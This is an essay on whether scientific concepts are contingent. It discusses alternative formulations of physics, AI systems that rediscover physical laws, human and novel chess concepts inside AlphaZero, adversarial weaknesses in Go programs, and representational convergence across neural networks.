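Pickering's case that physicists could have taken another path in 1970 is stronger than his case that this path would have led to equally good physics. His claim is also weaker than it sounds, because, as Hacking presents it, the alternative physics would be successful by standards that had developed along with it. Physicists who never fired electrons at protons, for example, wouldn't have to explain why some electrons bounce off at wide angles.

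### How different is different?

George Zweig, one of the two physicists who proposed quarks in 1964, called them "aces". If his name had caught on, physicists would have a different word for the same concept. To rule out trivial alternatives like this, the philosopher Léna Soler requires an alternative physics to be irreducibly different from ours. The two must contradict each other or be impossible to reconcile, for instance because the things in one can't exist if the other is right. Soler also thinks the dispute is about the long run, since two sciences that disagree for a century might still merge.

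Kinzel points out that people who call science contingent often mean different things, and proposes four questions that anyone making such a claim has to answer. The historian Peter Bowler, for example, has argued that biology would have developed very differently if Darwin had never written *On the Origin of Species*. His claim differs from Pickering's on all four questions.

| Question | Pickering on quarks | Bowler on Darwin |
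|---|---|---|
| How could the alternative have come about? | Physicists could have chosen differently at many points | Darwin might not have written his book |
| Which part of science would be different? | The theory of matter, and which experiments physicists relied on | The theory of evolution |
| How good would the alternative be? | As successful as ours, by its own standards | Not necessarily as successful |
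| How would it differ from ours? | It would have no quarks | It would lack natural selection and treat evolution as progress towards a goal |

Only Pickering's claim is contingentist in the strict sense, because Bowler doesn't say that the other biology would have done as well.

### Put up or shut up

Physicists tend to reply that contingentists should produce an alternative physics or stop talking about one. Hacking called this the demand to "put up or shut up". The philosopher Ian James Kidd considers it unfair, because developing a rival physics would take a community of scientists, a lot of money and many years. Soler adds that scientists usually settle on one theory and drop its competitors, so history contains few well-developed alternatives. If someone did find one, an inevitabilist could always say it was only temporarily as good as ours.

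Aylward (2019), in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, objects that the demand puts the whole burden of proof on contingentists. It makes sense only if we should believe inevitabilism until somebody refutes it, and Aylward finds no good argument for that. Contingentists could just as well ask inevitabilists for one result that couldn't have been otherwise. Aylward doesn't want contingentism to be the default either, and recommends judging each case separately. It could turn out that biologists might have done without genes but that physicists were bound to discover electrons.

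Inevitabilists also have trouble producing evidence. The first calculations of the speed of light, based on Ole Römer's seventeenth-century work, gave about 140,000 miles per second instead of the correct figure of about 186,000. An inevitabilist can say that Römer would have found the right figure with modern instruments and no mistakes. But as Hacking noted, this comes close to saying that anyone who does exactly what we did will get what we got. Independent discoveries would be better evidence, but they are rarer than they seem. Three botanists are famous for rediscovering Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900, but the historian Gregory Radick found that all three had already come across Mendel's work.

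Aylward is right that neither side should win by default. Still, a working alternative would be the best evidence a contingentist could offer in any particular case, so looking for one is reasonable. Our failure to imagine an alternative is weak evidence that none exists because, as the philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued, earlier scientists also failed to imagine the theories that replaced theirs.

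### One spring, three descriptions

Some apparent alternatives are the same theory in a different form. Suppose a 2 kg mass sits on a frictionless table, attached to a spring with a stiffness $k$ of 8 newtons per metre. Someone pulls the mass 10 cm from its resting position and lets go.

Newton's description uses forces. At a distance $x$ from its resting position, the mass feels a force of $-kx$ pulling it back. Force equals mass times acceleration, so

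$$m\ddot{x}=-kx,$$

where each dot means a rate of change over time. At the moment of release the force is 0.8 newtons and the acceleration is 0.4 metres per second squared, both towards the resting position. The mass then swings back and forth about once every 3.14 seconds.

Joseph-Louis Lagrange's description, from the eighteenth century, doesn't need forces. It uses the kinetic energy of the moving mass, $T=\tfrac12 m\dot{x}^2$, and the potential energy stored in the spring, $V=\tfrac12 kx^2$. The Lagrangian is the difference between them, $L=T-V$. Now consider all the ways the mass could travel from its starting point to its resting position in the first quarter of a swing. For each one, add up $L$ over time to get a total called the action. The real motion is the one for which small changes to the path make almost no difference to the action. In this example the real motion has an action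 of exactly zero, while moving at a constant speed would give about 0.0023 joule-seconds. The general condition is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot{x}}\right)=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x},$$

and putting in the spring's $L$ gives $m\ddot{x}=-kx$ again.

William Rowan Hamilton's description, from the 1830s, replaces velocity with momentum, $p=m\dot{x}$. The Hamiltonian is the total energy, $H=p^2/2m+\tfrac12 kx^2$, which stays at 0.04 joules throughout the motion. Two equations describe how things change:

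$$\dot{x}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}=\frac{p}{m},\qquad \dot{p}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}=-kx.$$

Combining them gives $m\ddot{x}=-kx$ once more.

These could be counted as three sets of concepts or as one. A simple rule, $H=p\dot{x}-L$, converts the Lagrangian into the Hamiltonian, and all three descriptions predict exactly the same motion. They therefore fall well short of Soler's irreducible difference, but they are useful for different things. Friction is easy to treat as a force and awkward to fit into the other two. Lagrange's method lets us describe a pendulum by its angle alone, without working out the tension in the string. Hamilton's gave Erwin Schrödinger a starting point for quantum mechanics. Philosophers also disagree about which description best captures the world's structure. Jill North argued for Hamilton's in 2009, and Erik Curiel argued for Lagrange's in 2014.

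I would call them three sets of concepts for one theory. Aliens who knew only Lagrangians would have converged with us, because we could translate everything they knew about springs. But like people who count in base eight, they would find some problems easier than we do and others harder.

### A rival with different contents

Quantum mechanics offers a more serious alternative, because its rival versions disagree about what exists. If physicists send electrons one at a time through a pair of slits, the places where they land gradually form the stripes that a wave would produce. On the usual textbook account, an electron has no definite position until someone measures it. In 1952 David Bohm, developing an idea that Louis de Broglie had presented in 1927, proposed that every electron always has a position. Each one goes through a single slit, while a wave goes through both and guides it. The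 wave $\psi$ obeys Schrödinger's usual equation, and in one dimension the electron's velocity is

$$v=\frac{\hbar}{m}\,\mathrm{Im}\!\left(\frac{1}{\psi}\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $\hbar$ is a constant of nature and Im means the imaginary part. If the electrons' starting positions follow the probabilities that textbook quantum mechanics assigns, their later positions will too, so Bohm's theory predicts the same stripes.

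In *Quantum Mechanics* (1994), the physicist and philosopher James Cushing argued that this version could easily have become the standard one. De Broglie largely gave up his theory after other physicists criticised it. Cushing thought that if someone had answered their objections at the time, later students would have learned that electrons follow paths, and the view that physicists actually adopted would have seemed needlessly strange. According to Aylward, Soler considers Bohm's theory a convincing answer to the demand for an alternative.

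Bohm's theory passes Soler's test, since an electron can't both have and lack a position. It is harder to judge whether the theory is equally successful. In Bohm's theory, a measurement in one place can instantly affect a particle far away, which is hard to reconcile with relativity, and physicists have developed the theory much less for high-energy processes that create new particles. A contingentist can fairly reply that far fewer people have worked on it. But most of the concepts physicists calculate with, including mass, energy and $\psi$, are the same in both versions. If physicists had adopted Bohm's version, they would picture the electron differently but solve many of the same equations.

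### Equations that outlive the ether

The philosopher John Worrall made a similar observation about theories that replace each other. In the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects. He believed that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic substance that filled all space. For light that hits glass head-on from the air, he found that the reflected fraction is

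$$R=\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is how many times slower light travels in the glass. For ordinary glass $n$ is about 1.5, so each surface reflects about 4% of the light. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the 1860s treats light as a wave in electric and magnetic fields, and physicists later abandoned the ether altogether. But Maxwell's theory leads to the same formula.

Worrall argued in 1989 that successful theories tend to be right about how things are related even when they are wrong about what those things are. This view, called structural realism, explains how Fresnel's theory of light could be so successful even though it assumed an ether that doesn't exist. There are two well-known objections to it. One is that old equations often survive only as approximations, as Newton's law of gravity does in Einstein's theory. The other, which the mathematician Max Newman raised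 in 1928, is that claiming only that the world contains some relations with a certain pattern is almost trivial, because any large enough collection of things contains such relations.

Worrall's example is also limited as evidence of what other minds would find. Maxwell and Fresnel belonged to the same tradition, and any new theory of light had to reproduce formulas that experiments had already confirmed. The survival of Fresnel's equations therefore shows that his successors had good reason to keep them, but not that a separate civilisation would have written them down. Alien physicists would have to agree that glass reflects 4% of the light, but they might calculate it in a way we would struggle to recognise.

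### Machines that rediscover physics

Computers could partly overcome Kidd's objection, since they can explore many theories without a large community of scientists. But the results so far depend heavily on what people build into the programs.

In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave a program 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes. On average it defined about 90 concepts and found 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy. It found two ways to define a ball's mass, by how far the ball stretches a hanging spring and by how fast it bounces on one. The two always agreed, so the program kept only one. It built the concept of energy in stages. Kinetic energy stayed constant when balls collided but not when springs were involved, so the program added a term for energy stored in the spring. Its version of the second law expresses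 forces as slopes of potential energy, a concept physicists developed long after Newton.

The title's claim that AI-Newton works "without prior physical knowledge" is overstated. Fang and colleagues told the program which objects were balls and which were springs, and gave it positions, lengths and times. They let it use arithmetic and rates of change, and had already divided possible concepts into changing quantities, fixed properties of objects and universal constants. They also had it turn any quantity that stayed constant into a new concept. Because the program was set up to look for fixed properties of balls, it had a good chance of finding mass.

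*Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes Albert, a system that searches for theories of particle physics. Albert started with the particles known before 1990, when the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson had not yet been discovered. Its only experimental input was the mass of the W boson, which carries the weak nuclear force. Its neural network, which had not been trained on physics texts, generated theories in a special language of about 200 symbols. After trying 320 candidates, Albert found six distinct theories, all of which included a particle with the top quark's properties. It estimated the particle's mass at 178.9 ± 5 GeV, and the measured value is 172.5 GeV.

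The missing quark was so easy to find because a theory of this kind is inconsistent unless certain sums come to zero. One involves the electric charges in each family of particles. The top quark has a charge of 2/3 and the bottom quark −1/3, and each comes in three varieties called colours. The tau has a charge of −1 and its neutrino has none. The total is

$$3\left(\tfrac23-\tfrac13\right)-1=0,$$

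but without the top quark it would be −2. This is good evidence that physicists with five quarks need a sixth. It doesn't show that they needed any in the first place, because Albert started with the other five, along with the basic symmetries of the accepted theory and the rules of quantum field theory. Pickering could accept the result without changing his mind.

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, gave networks more freedom by letting them learn something like either a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian. Each network learned one function for each physical system and predicted accelerations by combining 172 expressions built mostly from that function's rates of change. The researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting values. Training began with a spring and then added a pendulum, a planet, a spring moving at close to the speed of light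 and two invented systems.

On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks learned a function that adds kinetic and potential energy, as the Hamiltonian does. On the later systems they shifted towards subtracting one from the other, as the Lagrangian does. In a separate test on a double pendulum, a Lagrangian accounted for what the networks were doing with an $R^2$ of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for a Hamiltonian. ($R^2$ measures how well one set of numbers predicts another, and 1 is perfect.)

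The researchers suggest that the Lagrangian is the only accurate description left once the problems become hard enough. They acknowledge that this is partly due to the form of the data. The networks received positions and velocities, which a Lagrangian uses directly, whereas a Hamiltonian needs momentum. For a slow object with a mass of 1, momentum and velocity are the same number, so either description works, but near the speed of light momentum and velocity differ. If the networks had received momentum instead, most of them might well have ended up with Hamiltonians, so their agreement, though real, probably depends on the form of the data.

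### Kepler or Newton

In these three projects, the researchers designed systems to produce physical theories. A network that only has to predict what comes next may not develop the concept of force at all.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further on a sample of the forces acting on planets, to see whether it would work out the rest from Newton's law,

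$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for formulas that described its predictions in five different samples of solar systems, they found five different laws, all of them nonsense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

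Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that part of the explanation was how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting representation, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

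They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, they could read the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit from the network's internal values with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The number of visible positions determined whether the network learned the ellipses Johannes Kepler used to describe planetary orbits or the force Newton used to explain them decades later.

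We can see why from an approximate formula for a planet's next position:

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{next}}\approx 2\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}}-\mathbf{r}_{\text{before}}+\mathbf{a}\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. $\Delta t$ is the time between positions and $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A network given only two positions has to compute $\mathbf{a}$, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

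The network with the longer memory also made better predictions, because noise affects an ellipse fitted to many points less than a force calculated from two. Anyone choosing between these networks by accuracy alone would have picked Kepler's concepts over Newton's. That choice would have been reasonable for this task, because a single planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse. The ellipse becomes inadequate only when something else interferes, such as Jupiter pulling on a passing comet.

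Even the network with the short memory may not have had exactly our concept of force. Every simulated star had the same mass and the planets' masses played no role, so nothing in the data distinguished force from acceleration. It is also easier to find force in a network's internal values than to show that the network would use it on a new problem, the ability Vafa and colleagues tested.

Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner has the human concept. Restricting the learner's memory can make that concept more likely, as can requiring it to solve many kinds of problem with the same concepts. One of the networks that Fu, Liu and Tegmark studied relied on 20 of its 172 expressions when it had learned only the spring, but used six for the spring after it had learned four systems. Newton's concept of force was similarly useful because it covered falling apples and tides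 as well as planets. Some concepts may depend less on these conditions. Temperature is a good candidate, because many separate parts of a gas each give nearly the same information about it.

Another useful pressure is having to predict what will happen when someone intervenes. A learner can predict undisturbed orbits using ellipses, but it needs something more to predict what happens if someone pushes the planet. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration? (2026)* tests language models on simulated scenes with altered laws. A correct answer must match the true law's predictions for every intervention the test allows, but it may describe a different mechanism. This is a reasonable test of whether a model has understood a scene, but a model could pass with concepts quite unlike ours.

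Models of real materials show some convergence, though no one designed them to find laws. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Their representations were noticeably similar, even though some models received the positions of atoms in space and others received chemical formulas written as text. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more closely its representations resembled those of the best model.

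However, many of these models learned from simulations based on existing physics, so they can't show what a learner without that physics would find. Agreement between them wasn't always a sign of knowledge either. When the researchers tested materials models on molecules very different from their training data, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information.

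## Chess concepts learned without human games

Most of the AI systems described so far learned from data that people had already shaped, through colour codes, base-ten numerals or existing physics. A program that learns chess by self-play, playing only against itself, has far less to copy. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random moves, trained on no human games, and became stronger than any human player. If AlphaZero has a concept of king safety, it can't have learned it from a chess book, so finding the concept there would be more independent evidence than finding it in a language model.

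AlphaZero has no human senses and took no part in the history of chess, so a concept it shares with human players probably depends on neither. But it plays the same game as they do, with the same pieces, board and aim. Chess is also a human invention, and a mind that had never played it would have no use for king safety. Self-play can therefore show whether different minds form the same concepts when given the same task, but not whether they would form them without it.

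### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a number $v$ between −1 and 1 for the expected result. The search uses these to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and $v$ comes closer to the actual result of the game. Nothing in this process rewards playing or thinking like a human.

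McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked inside the network for human concepts that a computer could calculate. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers had written formulas for concepts such as material (the total value of a player's pieces), mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and king safety.

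To find a concept, the researchers used a probe, which is a simple formula that tries to predict the concept from a network's internal values. If $z$ is the list of values in one layer for a given position, and $c$ is the concept's score for that position, the probe predicts $w\cdot z+b$. The researchers chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\text{average of }(w\cdot z+b-c)^2\;+\;\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

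over as many as 100,000 positions from human games. The last term is a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The researchers then tested the probe on 30,000 new positions. They adjusted only the probe, so AlphaZero itself learned nothing from the human games.

The researchers repeated this for all 20 layers of the network's main body, and for versions of the network saved at different points in a million training steps. Probes on the raw board position and on an untrained network did badly for many concepts, which suggests that training had made those concepts easier to extract. Accuracy typically stayed low until about 32,000 steps. In versions saved after that, it rose through roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. The researchers could at least partly extract concepts such as whether the player is in check, whether the player can capture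 the enemy queen, and whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move.

### Material first, king safety later

A second analysis related the concepts to AlphaZero's judgement of who was winning. McGrath and colleagues predicted $v$ using

$$\hat v=\tanh(w\cdot c+b),$$

where $c$ is now a list of several concept scores and the function $\tanh$ keeps the answer between −1 and 1. When the list contained only the differences in the number of each piece, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn: about three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. This took about 128,000 training steps.

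Of six broader concepts from Stockfish, material and space had a detectable weight after only 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility did not until 8,000, and their weights increased substantially from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reached similar conclusions from the games before seeing the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 because it misjudged material, and that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. Human beginners also tend to learn what the pieces are worth before they learn when an attack on the king will work.

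AlphaZero's choice of openings developed differently from that of human players. It began by giving all 20 first moves about the same probability and gradually narrowed them down. In the earliest recorded human games, nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares, and alternatives became popular only over the following centuries. However, those records mostly come from fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

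Separate training runs didn't always produce the same preferences either. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, which many experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting values. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85%. This is contingency on a very small scale, because the runs had the same rules and training method, and chance determined which reply became more likely when neither was clearly better.

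### Finding a concept is not finding its use

A successful probe shows that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. For example, if a network only counted the pieces on the board, a probe could still estimate from the network's values how many moves the players had made, because players capture pieces as a game goes on. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the network had a concept of time.

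McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for imbalance, a Stockfish measure that adjusts for how well particular combinations of pieces work together. They could extract it from the early layers but not from the last layer of the network's main body, and it had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's value estimate, $v$. Even a large weight would have shown only a correlation. A more direct test of whether a network uses a concept is to change the concept's representation and see whether the output changes as expected, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did when they swapped one number for another inside a language model.

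Probes can also make a network look less human than it is. As AlphaZero improved, its representation of threats first became more like Stockfish 8's measure and then less like it. AlphaZero may have been moving away from human concepts, or it may have come to understand threats better than Stockfish's formula, which only roughly captures what a grandmaster means by a threat.

Some of the differences came from how the two programs divide the work between evaluation and search. The researchers examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In all 12 of these where the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to look ahead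 slightly. Two programs with the same task can thus need different concepts if they search differently.

### Concepts that people didn't have

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers thought to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't have.

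They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse one that it had considered. If a plan aims to make the pieces more active, for example, then something in the network that represents activity should be higher along the preferred continuation. So the researchers looked for a direction $v_c$, a list of weights on the network's internal values, that solved

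$$\min\lVert v_c\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v_c\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v_c\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step }t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's values after $t$ moves of the better and worse continuations. Some margin is also needed, since a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition. Keeping the weights small makes the direction depend on few values. Finding the direction is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is the best only among those near it. To rule out accidental directions, the researchers compared the preferred continuation with several worse ones that branched off at different moves. They also reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

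This produced many directions, and some applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each direction, they collected other positions where it also separated good continuations from bad. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. If the concept was useful, the student should improve more than it would by training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

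The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran human and AlphaZero games through the network and found the main directions in which its values varied for each set of games. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the top $k$ human directions $u_i^{h}$ and, separately, from the top $k$ AlphaZero directions $u_i^{a}$. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v_c-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v_c-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

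A concept passed only if the AlphaZero directions did better for every $k$ the researchers tried. This removed 27.1% of the candidates left after the first filter, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both. A high score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, though some human player may still have had the idea.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

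| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still stand better. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

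Human players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so the novelty is in how AlphaZero combined these ideas and when it used them. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a slow queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept nevertheless went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. People may be able to partly learn the concept from examples before anybody can define it.

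Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. That is encouraging, but the sample is only four people. If studying had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in sixteen. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but this much variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported standard error.

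There was also no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. The results make it plausible that exceptional players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but they can't show how many of those ideas people could learn, or whether ordinary players could learn any.

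The filters also favoured this result. Before any grandmaster saw a puzzle, the researchers discarded every concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from a small set of examples. People could apparently learn some of the new concepts found so far, but that is little evidence of whether they could learn the discarded ones.

Some differences between AlphaZero and human players may come from their aims. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), points out that AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions on the assumption that both sides play perfectly. A human player can also win by exploiting an opponent's tiredness or lack of time, so a solid, simple plan may be worth more to a person than to AlphaZero.

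### A chess model that learned from people

The more recent *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) seems to show human concepts fading in the later layers of a network. The researchers studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed it for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects a knight). The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15, compared with about 50% for guessing.

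This model provides much less independent evidence than AlphaZero. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the model, describes training it on positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning for every legal move in each position, and the transformer learned to predict these estimates. The estimates were indirectly human too, because Stockfish 16's own network learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb.

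Lomasov and colleagues conclude from the fall in probe accuracy that the deeper layers develop "alien representations", but there is a simpler explanation. The last layers have to produce an estimate for one move, so they may discard information about the board that the network no longer needs. AlphaZero's imbalance measure also disappeared before the end of the network. Failing to find six human concepts in a layer doesn't show that unfamiliar ones have replaced them. The high accuracy in early layers is also hard to interpret, because the study doesn't report how well the probes do on an untrained network.

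The researchers tested whether the model had merely memorised common patterns by using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start. Experts chose and labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The probes were less accurate on these than on ordinary chess positions. For example, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with the most successful type of probe. The paper describes the drop as 10–20%, but its own results show falls of between 1.5 and 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the probe. The probes kept most of their accuracy, so the model's representations of these concepts didn't depend entirely on familiar openings. Part of the drop may also be due to the probes, which were trained only on ordinary positions.

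### Circles in Go

AlphaZero's chess suggests that different minds given the same task learn many of the same concepts, along with some new ones. In the board game Go, a program can play at a superhuman level yet lack a concept that human amateurs find easy.

Players of Go take turns placing stones on a grid. A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. The group is alive if the opponent can never fill the last of those points, usually because the group encloses two separate spaces. Deciding which groups are alive is one of the first things a beginner learns.

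In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a much stronger Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. Their program got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that could easily beat the best human players. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacking program was otherwise so weak that human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

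Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix this. KataGo's developer had already added circular positions to its training, and the updated versions learned to beat the original attack. But one of the new attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained still won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024, the latest they tested, even when KataGo searched extensively before each move. They also trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds, but the final attacker still won 42% of games when the defender searched the same amount.

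The third attempt changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it lost 78% of its games to a similar attack. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only itself may rarely encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

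The same training method may explain why chess programs learned concepts that people use and why Go programs failed against large rings of stones. Every game of chess requires both players to protect a king, so any successful learner needs something like king safety. Far fewer Go games involve a large ring, so a program can win nearly all its games with a concept of a living group that works only for the usual shapes. People found the new attacks, which used slightly different rings, no harder to deal with than the old ones. A person who understands how capture works can apply the same concept to a ring of any size, but the programs had to learn about each variation almost separately.

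## Everyday objects in vision and language models

Cups are sized for human hands and mouths, and a creature that drank through its skin would have no reason to make one. But anyone who looked at enough photographs of kitchens would notice that cups look alike and often stand on saucers, and anyone who read enough about kitchens would notice that the words "cup" and "saucer" often appear together. Vision models learn from pictures and language models learn from text, so comparing them can show whether learners with different kinds of data group everyday objects in the same way.

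### Who is near whom

Researchers compare two networks by checking whether they place the same items near each other, because comparing the networks' numbers directly doesn't show whether they agree. One network may represent a photograph of a dog with 768 numbers while another represents the word "dog" with 3,200, and nothing makes the fifth number in one correspond to the fifth in the other. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that even the same network, trained twice on the same data, will have different numbers for "cat" each time. In both versions, though, "cat" relates to everything else in the same way.

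In a hypothetical example, one network is trained only on pictures of five animals and another only on text about them. The picture network places animals with similar bodies closest together, while the text network places pets near other pets and wild animals near other wild animals. The table lists each animal's two nearest neighbours, nearest first.

| Animal | Picture network | Text network | Shared when k = 1 | Shared when k = 2 |
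|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 0 | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, lion | lion, dog | 0 | 2 |
| Cat | lion, dog | dog, lion | 0 | 2 |
| Lion | cat, wolf | wolf, cat | 0 | 2 |
| Goldfish | cat, lion | cat, dog | 1 | 1 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average fraction of neighbours that two networks have in common. If $N_k^a(i)$ and $N_k^b(i)$ are the sets of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the two networks, the score for $n$ items is

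$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^a(i)\cap N_k^b(i)|}{k}.$$

When $k$ is 1, only the goldfish has the same neighbour in both networks, so the score is 0.2. When $k$ is 2, each of the first four animals has the same two neighbours in both networks, and the goldfish has one of two in common, which gives $(1+1+1+1+0.5)/5=0.9$. When $k$ is 4, the score has to be 1, because every other animal counts as a neighbour. Two unrelated networks would average $k/(n-1)$, or 0.25 when $k$ is 1 and 0.5 when $k$ is 2. The same pair of networks can appear to disagree or to agree almost perfectly, depending on how many neighbours we count.

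### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things on a wall. Pictures and text are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks are gradually learning to represent the things that cast them.

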